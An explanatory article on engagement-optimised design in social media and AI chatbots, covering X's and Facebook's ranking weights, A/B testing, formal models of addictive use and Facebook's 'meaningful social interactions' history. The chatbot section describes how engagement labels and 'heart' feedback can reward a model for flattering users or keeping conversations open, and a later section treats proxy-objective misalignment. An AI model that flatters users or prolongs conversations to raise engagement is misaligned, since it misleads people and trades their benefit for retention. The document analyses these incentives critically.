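# Engagement-optimised design and user protection in social media and AI chatbots

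## How engagement is measured and built into products

Engagement-optimised design is the practice of using measurements of how much people use a digital product to decide what it shows them and which features it has. Engagement is this measured use, including time spent, return visits, clicks, likes, comments and messages sent. Social media companies such as Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) run their products largely this way, and AI chatbot companies now collect many of the same figures. The practice is controversial because people can use a product heavily without being better off. Critics, including many plaintiffs in US courts, say the practice has harmed users, especially adolescents. The companies dispute this. Much of the argument is about what the companies measure and what they do with the numbers.

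### Why use is money

Most social media services charge their users nothing and live on advertising. Their revenue is, roughly, a product of four quantities:

revenue = users × time per user × adverts shown per minute × price per advert

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising, and an average of 3.60 billion people used at least one of its apps each day (Meta, 2026). Advertising revenue was therefore about $16.50 per daily user for the quarter, or 18 cents a day. Compared with a year earlier, Meta delivered 14% more adverts at a 12% higher price, which accounts for nearly all of the 27% rise in advertising revenue. The number of daily users grew by only 3%, so the average person saw about 11% more adverts. The published figures do not show whether people stayed longer or Meta showed them more adverts per minute. Total revenue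 reached $64.6 billion in the third quarter (Meta, 2026).

Based on the second-quarter figures, one per cent more time on the apps, with the same number of adverts per minute, would be worth around $590 million a quarter. In practice it would be worth somewhat less, because a larger supply of adverts tends to lower their price. A change that adds twenty seconds to half an hour of daily use is therefore worth a good deal of engineering effort.

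Companies measure engagement in a few standard ways. *Daily active users* are the different people who open a service on a given day. *Time spent* is the total number of minutes they use it. A *session* is one continuous visit, which ends when the user leaves or does nothing for a set period. A person's daily time is the number of sessions multiplied by their average length. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a given period. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 400 open it on 8 March, its seven-day retention is 40%. Companies watch retention closely because a service that loses most of its new users has to keep finding others to stay the same size.

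### From candidate posts to a feed

Recommender systems do more to raise these numbers than any other software. They predict how a user will react to each available item and rank the items by those predictions. X has published more of its system than any other large platform, so its system is the easiest to follow step by step.

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts match the user's apparent interests. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, counted about 1,700 candidates. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each one, among other actions. In the version they audited, which X released in 2025, the model made fifteen such predictions per post. Engineers train such models on records of which posts people saw and what they did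 next. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, both before and after ranking, and the last stage mixes the ranked posts with adverts and suggested accounts.

Between the predictions and the finished feed comes the step that matters most here. The software has to turn fifteen probabilities into a single order, and it does so with a ranking score:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

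Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 3%.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts as 1 like | Score if a comment counts as 15 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.01 = **0.11** | 0.10 + 0.15 = **0.25** |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.03 = **0.07** | 0.04 + 0.45 = **0.49** |

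If likes and comments have equal weight, the user sees A first. B moves ahead once a comment counts for more than three likes, and it leads by a wide margin when a comment counts for fifteen. Only the weights have changed, not the posts or the predictions. If B is the post that starts quarrels, a company that raises the weight of comments this way has decided to show more quarrels, perhaps without anyone describing the decision in those terms.

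Li and Gao (2026) make the same distinction in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describing the predictions as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. They also point out that because the software adds the terms, any reaction can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. For example, a post that nobody will answer thoughtfully can make up the lost score with enough quick likes.

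### Formulas in use at YouTube and X

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that drew views, which in practice meant clicks. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it would now favour videos people actually watched over those they clicked on and then abandoned. For example, if a hundred people see a lurid thumbnail and ten click but leave after twenty seconds, the video earns 200 seconds of watch time. If a hundred people see a plainer thumbnail and four click and stay for five minutes, that video earns 1,200 seconds, so it does better on watch time despite getting fewer clicks.

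When YouTube changed how it ranked videos, daily views fell by about 20% in one day, Business Insider reported. "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" recalled Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's engineering director. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the change was meant to reduce deceptive "clickbait". An employee named Lee told Digital Trends that tests had persuaded the team that the old ranking gave users a bad experience and that they "might not come back". YouTube also said it wanted to grow. People were watching over four billion hours of its videos a month, but the average household also watched several hours of television a day, and YouTube wanted to become the more important medium. The interests of viewers and the company aligned in this case, so we cannot tell from it which the company would have chosen if they had conflicted.

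Watch time is harder to win by deception than a click, but it is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and people can spend an evening on videos they would rather have skipped. By 2019, according to Fortune, YouTube was working on another measure, "quality watch time", but had not decided how it would work. In 2018, Facebook changed its own weights to favour comments and exchanges between friends.

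X's formula can be inspected more closely because the company has published code, first in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again in 2025. Li and Gao give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. Bekavac and Mayer found thirty ranking weights in the 2025 release, but all were set to a default of zero, and the published code did not include the values in use. Readers could therefore see which reactions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's ranking.

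On 13 August 2026, X also published the working weights. The code base grew to roughly 10 to 15 times its earlier size, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026) noted in the Russian technology report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post now counted forty times as much as liking it. The prediction model is also new and is related to X's language model Grok, but the score keeps its old form, which X describes as a weighted combination of predicted reactions.

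The weights keep moving. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, goes through each release of the code as a user of the platform and gave these values in early December 2026:

| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 1 |
| Click | 0.274 | 0.4 |
| Bookmark | 0 | 0 |
| New follow from the post | 4 | 6 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 28 |
| Reply between two users who follow each other | 20 | 28 |
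| Block | −31.2 | −44 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | −79 |
| Mute | −58.8 | −83 |
| Report | −234 | −331 |

These numbers are multipliers on predictions. A post's score falls in proportion to the predicted probability of a report, before anyone presses "report", rather than by the full 234 points when someone does. The negative numbers are still large enough to matter. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.071 to a post's score, while a 0.1% chance that the reader will press "not interested" subtracts 0.056.

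X's ranking takes account of negative feedback as well as clicks. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula because it lets users teach the system what they do not want. The weight on "not interested" has risen four times since August, from −43.2. But a company that cares only about retention would also penalise posts that annoy people, because annoyed people leave. The penalty also does nothing about material that leaves users worse off but that they keep choosing, because they never press the button.

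Moderate changes to the weights affect the order of posts less than the example of posts A and B suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system, trained it on posts about the 2024 US election, and applied the weights of August 2026, which cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.995, where 1 would mean no change. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 1,489 gave a correlation of 0.95 or more with the original order. Posts that are likely to get one reaction tend to be likely to get others. The result comes from a reconstruction with one kind of content, and the posts that do change places may be precisely the contentious ones, but it is a reason to be careful with claims that a company transformed its feed by editing one number.

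Outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code a platform runs, as Bekavac and Mayer note. Mick could not establish whether one recent change was live because the last switch was missing from the release. Once the weights are public, people also write posts to score well on them. In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and it says that predicted replies to a post with such a label no longer count towards the post's score.

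### How companies choose features

A product team usually works towards a numerical target, such as raising seven-day retention among new users by the end of the quarter, and its managers judge proposals by their effect on that figure. Fortune reported that company-wide metrics guided most business and technical decisions at YouTube, from the design of the recommender system to how the company paid its staff.

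The standard way to judge a proposed change is an A/B test, in which a company gives the changed product to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. Random selection makes the two groups alike in everything except the change, so any difference in use beyond what chance would produce must come from the change. If the target metric rises, the team launches the new version to everyone; otherwise it drops the idea or adjusts it and tries again. X's code supports such tests. Bekavac and Mayer found that its settings can differ between experiment groups, so two people who open the app at the same moment may be subject to different ranking rules.

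These tests can detect very small changes because they include so many users. Suppose people use an app for an average of 30 minutes a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of 40 minutes. With ten million users in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about one second between the two averages. The company can detect a change of little more than two seconds a day, which no user would notice, and can accumulate hundreds of such gains over the years. The test cannot detect effects the company does not record, such as lost sleep, or effects that take a year to appear when the test lasts two weeks.

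Several familiar features suit this way of working. *Infinite scroll* loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the screen. This removes the decision to go on that a user would face at the end of a page, and sessions tend to lengthen. *Autoplay* does the same for video by starting the next clip unless the viewer intervenes, so stopping takes slightly more effort than continuing.

*Notifications* start sessions that would otherwise not have happened. Some carry real news, such as a message from a friend. The company generates others itself, for instance to announce that an acquaintance has posted for the first time in a while, and it can choose who receives them using the same kind of prediction that orders the feed. A *streak* is a running count of consecutive days on which a person has used a product, or on which two people have exchanged messages, as on Snapchat. Missing one day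 resets it to zero. People have more to lose as the count grows, which directly encourages daily visits and retention.

*Like counts* affect people who post as well as people who read. Someone who has posted a photograph has a reason to return to check its count, and can compare it with the counts on other people's posts. A high count encourages them to post again, which gives other users more to look at. Each of these features has some use to users. People want to know when a friend has written, and some learners like having a streak that keeps them practising Spanish. A test that measures time spent or daily visits combines welcome and unwelcome use in a single figure.

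Because a single target can mislead, companies usually add a *guardrail metric*, a measure that a change must not worsen even if it improves the main target. For example, a team could increase daily visits by sending more notifications, but a guardrail on the share of people who turn notifications off or delete the app limits how many it can send. Other common guardrails are crashes, loading time, user reports and advertising revenue.

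How well guardrail measures protect users depends on which ones a company picks and how it interprets the results. Teams often treat a guardrail as satisfied if the test shows no statistically significant worsening, which is a weak requirement for rare harms. If a certain kind of distressing post reaches one user in 10,000 during a test, about ten people will see it in an unchanged group of 100,000. If the new version raises that to fifteen in a group of the same size, the harm has increased by half, but random variation could easily account for the five extra cases, so the change passes. A stricter rule would require teams to show that any increase is smaller than a stated limit, which takes far larger groups.

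Guardrails can also work against protection. When engagement is the measure that must not fall, the safety team has to show that its proposal will not reduce it. A guardrail on daily views would have blocked YouTube's switch to watch time.

### Chatbots

Chatbot companies can track daily users, sessions and retention, as social networks do, and they also have some measures of their own. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a paper on the companion app Chai, uses average conversation length, how often users ask the chatbot to retry a reply, and users' star ratings. Unlike a social network funded by adverts, a chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when a subscriber sends more messages, and each reply adds to the company's computing bill. Retention is the measure most closely tied to its revenue, because subscribers who stop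 coming back eventually stop paying. If a chatbot carries adverts, more use brings in more revenue, as it does on social media.

The larger difference is that a recommender system chooses among posts that other people have written, while a chatbot writes its own replies. The company can therefore use feedback from users to train the underlying language model to produce more of the replies that they rate highly or respond to.

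In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the developer first picks a signal, a heart that users can attach to a reply. The developer records many conversations and replies, marking each reply 1 if the feedback was positive and 0 if it was negative. These records are used to train a second model, the *reward model*, to estimate how likely a new reply is to earn a heart. During training, the chatbot produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well. A developer can combine this score with others, for accuracy or safety, but then has to decide how much each one counts, as with ranking weights.

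Besides hearts, the paper lists thumbs up and down, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. It recommends signals that are plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, and it treats retention and engagement as indicators of that satisfaction. So even a signal that looks like a simple expression of approval may have been chosen because it predicts return visits. The paper says the first choice of signal is often based on "vibes" and checked afterwards.

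An engagement label can reward something its designers didn't intend. In one of the Chai paper's schemes, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least a certain number of further messages after it. If that number is three, the last replies in every conversation count as failures. This is reasonable if the user left out of boredom, but an answer that settled the user's question gets the same mark, so training on this rule gives a model an incentive to keep the conversation open. Hearts are also ambiguous, because people may give one for a reply that was right or one that was flattering, and the training data record a 1 in either case.

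## What formal models predict when a platform maximises engagement

Likes, long sessions and return visits do not necessarily mean that the user benefited. Economists and computer scientists have studied when such signals mislead by building formal models, in which they write a few assumptions about users and companies as equations and derive what follows. A model cannot establish that a real product harms anyone, but it can show what would have to be true of the product and its users for harm to follow, and therefore what is worth measuring.

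### When more use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading that behaviour, not from greed. The paper opens with the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato crisps that one guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love crisps or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl.

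Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if the item appeals, moves straight on to the next. The reflective self has the preferences that count as the user's real ones. It decides whether to open the app at all, but once inside it can leave only when the impulsive self has lost interest. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
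- *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise do with the same time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The authors call this "moreishness".

A session then has two parts. For the first 1/(1 − q) items, on average, the user gains v − W per item. After that the reflective self has had enough, but the user goes on scrolling until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the two parts gives

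expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self stays away and both figures are zero.

Moreishness adds to the length of a session and subtracts from its benefit. Suppose that W is 1 and v is 2:

| | q | p | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
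| Content of more lasting interest | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| More moreish again | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test of either the second or the third row would show sessions growing from five items to eight, although the user's benefit rises by 60% in one row and falls by 60% in the other.

Measuring the full distribution of session lengths instead of just the average does not solve the problem, because p and q affect that distribution in the same way. If items are worth 4, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, sessions average six items and the benefit is 14. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged but reduces the benefit to 2.

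In the last rows of the table, a company that keeps making its content more moreish sees use climb until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement on this path peaks where the user gets nothing from the product. Real changes are usually mixed, since a more gripping video may also be a better one. In their mixed case, benefit and engagement rise together at first, then benefit falls while engagement keeps rising. A company with good evidence that engagement had served its users well could therefore pass the point where benefit starts to fall without seeing any change in the engagement trend.

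Engagement can also be a misleading measure when nobody is hooked. Content may hold people longer because each item does less for them, as when a long series of instructional videos covers what one short video could have. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the paper shows that maximising engagement brings users close to the greatest benefit available. It compares such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

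The model leaves out habit, so using the product today does not change how much anyone wants it tomorrow. It also assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts what a visit will bring. This rules out the possibility that people who underestimate how long they will stay could keep visiting even though the visits leave them worse off.

### Temptation and the user's own efforts

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, apply a similar idea to the choice of what to watch. Every item has some *enrichment*, the value the user really wants, and some *temptation*, its immediate pull. The user picks whichever option has the highest score:

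choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The user's options include the recommended items and whatever they could do off the platform. If λ is 0.25, a documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 scores 3.5, and a gossip clip with enrichment 2 and temptation 6 scores 5. If the best alternative off the platform scores 3, a user who sees only the documentary will watch it. If the platform also recommends the clip, the user picks the clip, and enrichment falls from 8 to 2. In this model there is no limit to the harm one extra recommendation can do, whereas in standard theory an extra option can at worst waste a moment, because people can ignore it.

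Recommending only enriching items doesn't work either, because users may not choose to watch them. For example, one of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The paper's algorithm picks the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the chance that the user will do something else. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, it outperformed ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation alone and enrichment alone.

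How well click-based ranking performed depended on what people would otherwise have been doing. If the alternative was tempting but of little value, such as online gambling, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment, because cat videos kept people from gambling. If the alternative was studying for an exam, the same videos did harm. The simulated users were built to follow the model, so these results show that the algorithm works if people behave this way, but they are not evidence that people do.

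Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models what a user must do to retrain a feed they dislike. Suppose tempting items hold a person for ten minutes and better ones for four. The person has to refuse more than 60% of the tempting items before the better ones bring the platform more time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so refusing is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. The others end up serving the algorithm's objective. Users may need to look a long way ahead, but Shirali finds that even a small signal that takes effort to send, such as an extra click to register disinterest, can shorten that horizon considerably. X's "not interested" button is such a signal, as long as the company gives it weight.

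A recommender may also serve people best by recommending nothing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes a system that suggests an outing only if its benefit to the person is likely enough to exceed the cost of the trip. Otherwise the system can make no suggestion and leave the choice to them. On a social network, the equivalent of the trip's cost is the user's time, and a platform that earns money from that time has little reason to count it against a recommendation.

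### Measures that leave something out

A divided self is not the only source of trouble. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a designer who values several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. The designer's true utility rises with every attribute. So does the use of resources, and resources are limited. Writing s for the list of attributes and C for the constraint, the machine can reach only states in which

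C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute

Once the machine reaches this limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another, and lowering an attribute that the objective leaves out does not reduce the objective's value.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose a feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designer tells the system to maximise the first two. The system can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, which is the best possible. Someone who checked true utility at that point would find a large improvement. But the system can still increase the first two, so it continues to roughly 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start,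 although the sum of the first two has risen from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

The loss can be larger under the general theorem. Optimising any fixed, incomplete objective for long enough pushes true utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included, if two conditions hold. Every direction of change must eventually become impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example above, the loss stops at 14.1 because no attribute goes below zero. If the omitted attribute is a teenager's sleep, the harm depends heavily on how far it can fall.

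The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so it does not show when a particular feed will become harmful. It also assumes that the machine optimises only the proxy score. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that values both a proxy score and its firm's expected profit. That agent diverts resources to the score only until the lost business income outweighs the gain. This is closer to the case of a platform that eventually loses money by neglecting its users, though the prospect of lost income limits only the harms that reduce profit.

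Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. One is to make the machine hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. Guardrail metrics do this only partially, because a company can set them only on things it has thought of and can measure. The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the objective is revised. The two can be combined: the designer repeatedly lets the machine trade the most valuable attribute against the least valuable while the rest stay fixed, and the process converges on the best possible state. All three approaches require a designer who knows what matters at each step and wants to act on it.

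### Competition for attention

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, show when a rival with a less manipulative product fails to win users over. In their model, platforms are free, earn more when they get more attention, and choose how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is worse to join, but each extra minute on it is more rewarding. People therefore prefer to join less addictive platforms but, once they have joined several, spend more time on the more addictive ones.

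If a person gives attention a to a platform with addictiveness d, the person's total benefit is

sum over platforms of u(a, d) − C(total attention), with total attention ≤ A

where u is the value of the service, C is the cost of the time and A is the most attention the person has to give. The authors illustrate the model with u = 1 − e^−(a − d) and a time cost of half the total attention. Solving that case for two values of A gives:

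| Attention available | Number of platforms | Addictiveness of each | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When attention is scarce, the user already gives a single platform all the attention they have, so the platform gains nothing by becoming more addictive. If there are two platforms, each can take time from the other by becoming more addictive, and the user ends up worse off than with one. When attention is plentiful, a single platform can increase total use, and it raises addictiveness until the user is barely willing to stay. In this case a second platform makes the user better off, because they can switch to it.

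The scarce-attention result assumes that a monopolist picks the less addictive design when profits are equal. Ichihashi and Kim can drop that assumption if addictive features cost money to build. If the cost is high enough, competition makes products more addictive however much attention people have, and platforms would earn more if they all accepted a cap. A legal limit on use would fully solve the problem under a monopoly but only reduce it under competition, because platforms would still compete for the permitted hours. A person who adopts such a limit alone cannot expect better products, since platforms do not redesign them for one user.

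In this model, companies that charge a flat price and earn nothing from attention choose zero addictiveness. Users are not always better off, because the price can exceed what they gain from the better service. The result applies to a single purchase. The model does not include the reason sellers have to encourage habit when people renew a subscription every month, as they do for most chatbots.

The predictions in this section all depend on features that make a service worse overall but harder to stop using. If a feature makes the service both more attractive to join and more absorbing, competition improves quality. Autoplay could be either kind of feature, depending on the viewer and the content.

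### The case for trusting users' choices

If someone opens an app every day for years when they could read, see friends or use other apps, that is fairly good evidence that they get something from it. Economists call this reasoning *revealed preference*. People know things about their own lives that researchers don't, and a critic who calls an hour of comedy clips worthless may just have different tastes. The reasoning holds in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues when p is zero and items are of similar value. Uğurel and Yabe also cite a large field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a uniform bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven.

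A company that needs its users for years has a further reason to satisfy them. Saig and Rosenfeld argue in *Learning to Take a Break* that blindly pushing consumption risks burning users out and driving them away. A fuller treatment, *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), models interest as running down with extended use, and users who get poor recommendations visit less and less until they leave. In this model, a company that maximised engagement over a long enough period would sometimes tell its users to take a break.

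Companies have seen effects of this kind. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Facebook removed some measures of content quality from the ranking for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, then recovered and was higher within three months. Several platforms had also kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and came back less often. The ordinary feeds in that comparison used quality signals as well as predicted engagement, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement ranking alone.

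This reply refutes the claim that a profit-seeking company must always prefer the most gripping content. But retention only guarantees that users expect to do a little better than they would with their next-best option. The person in the fourth row of the first table comes back every day for a benefit of 0.1, though the company could have provided 5. Users will stay with a bad product if the alternatives are poor. People may stay on a network only because their friends are there, which would explain why some users say they wish everyone would quit.

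Companies may also fail to act on their long-run interest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments companies use to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, too short to have caught either reversal. Finding the ranking weights that maximise long-term retention is a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. People also engage with things they don't value. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

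Revealed preference is a good guide where people choose deliberately, predict their own use well and can easily leave. The retention argument applies when harm drives people away within the period that the company measures. The critics' case is strongest where use is impulsive, the alternatives are weak or the harm does not affect whether people return. Experiments have found self-control problems among social media users, so impulsive use does occur, but which argument fits better can differ between people and between videos in the same feed.

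### Observations that would separate the cases

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several tests for whether longer sessions reflect moreishness or a better product. A company can count how many people choose to come as well as how long they stay. When a product gets worse, people with the best alternatives leave first, so a change that lengthens sessions but reduces the number of visitors points to moreishness, while one that raises both points to a better product. The company can also ask people after a session how worthwhile it was. Beyond some session length, satisfaction falls as sessions get longer if the content is more moreish than lastingly interesting, and rises if the reverse is true.

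A reminder to take a break makes little difference to someone who still wants to watch, but it gives a hooked user a chance to leave. If many users left straight after the reminder, that would suggest they had been staying against their own wishes. A rise in the number of users who set themselves time limits as the company optimises its feed would suggest the same.

Return visits are harder to interpret. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) at Meta's AI research group try to separate what users value from what they engage with, and treat the likelihood of return as a better sign of value than clicks or watch time. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring them in depth predicted long-term retention, while a high volume of shallow browsing was often misleading. People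 also returned sooner after longer sessions, by a median of about 2.2 hours when sessions were split at five minutes. Because the comparison was observational, this may only show that keen users do more of everything, and a compulsive habit would produce the same pattern.

Surveys measure benefit to users more directly than engagement metrics do, but they provide little data. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items, and one reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Cunningham and colleagues add that ranking changes rarely affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect, so a test that finds no change in wellbeing is weak evidence of safety.

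In the competition model, it matters whether a new feature increases people's total time on all platforms or takes time from rivals. A company cannot determine this from its own A/B test without data from the other apps on the same phones.

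## What companies' own product tests showed about growth and protection

Companies test protective changes as well as profitable ones, but outsiders have seen few of the results. Meta has published some of its own results, but it chose which ones. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal papers to US regulators and Congress, and news organisations obtained copies. The papers include candid memos, though a memo often records only one team's view. Other facts come from lawsuits, where plaintiffs' lawyers quote the passages that help their case. The source of each number matters because reassuring numbers tend to come from the companies and damaging ones from leaks and plaintiffs.

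### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and wrote fewer original posts. In January 2018 the company changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the feed would prioritise posts that start conversations between people. Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and he cited research that found passive viewing worse for wellbeing than contact with others. The leaked papers also show a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

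Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. As Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported from the leaked papers, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more posts the authors would go on to write. The weights therefore reflected partly what people valued and partly what kept them posting. They came out as follows:

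| Interaction | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two accounts agree, except that Hagey and Horwitz report 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a "significant" RSVP. A comment was significant if it had about five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for the two people's relationship, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A six-word comment from one stranger to another earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, whether it was kind or insulting.

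A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company ran three tests of MSI, at various strengths, on a subset of users before launching it. By the company's own measures, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. An internal review from November 2019 also credited MSI with higher revenue and more time spent looking at the News Feed during 2018. Both findings about time may be right, because one covers the whole platform and the other only the feed.

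The gains were uneven and some did not last. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was showing more video in eleven countries to compensate. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users had already told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

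Staff researchers also studied what the new ranking spread, and wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". In November 2018 an analyst found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and then found the same pattern across 13 other publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since an infuriating story could attract both. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", though BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had reason to object to any change that reduced it.

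Political parties gave the most specific account of how they had changed their behaviour. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and they had an interest in blaming Facebook for their negative campaigning. An outside firm measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have increased hostility anyway. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

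Li and Gao reconstructed X's ranking and found that large changes to the weights barely altered the order of posts. But they held the posts fixed, so their test could not capture people writing different posts once they knew what the ranking rewarded. If the parties' account is right, that change in what people wrote caused much of the damage at Facebook.

### The weights Facebook changed

Some of the proposed fixes concerned "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that raised a post in someone's feed if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. A post could rank highly for a user who had little interest in it, because that user might pass it on to others who would argue about it. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring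 of 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other content. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". A protective change could therefore be rejected for lowering MSI too much, even though the metric had begun as a stand-in for wellbeing.

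In an undated internal plan, Facebook staff proposed removing the downstream boost from all content in countries at risk of violence. They explained that a change limited to civic posts would miss many of them, because the software often failed to recognise civic posts in those countries. They intended to judge the experiment by its effect on inflammatory content, misinformation, meaningful social interactions (MSI) and sessions. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood of comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement measures had come to outweigh the benefits.

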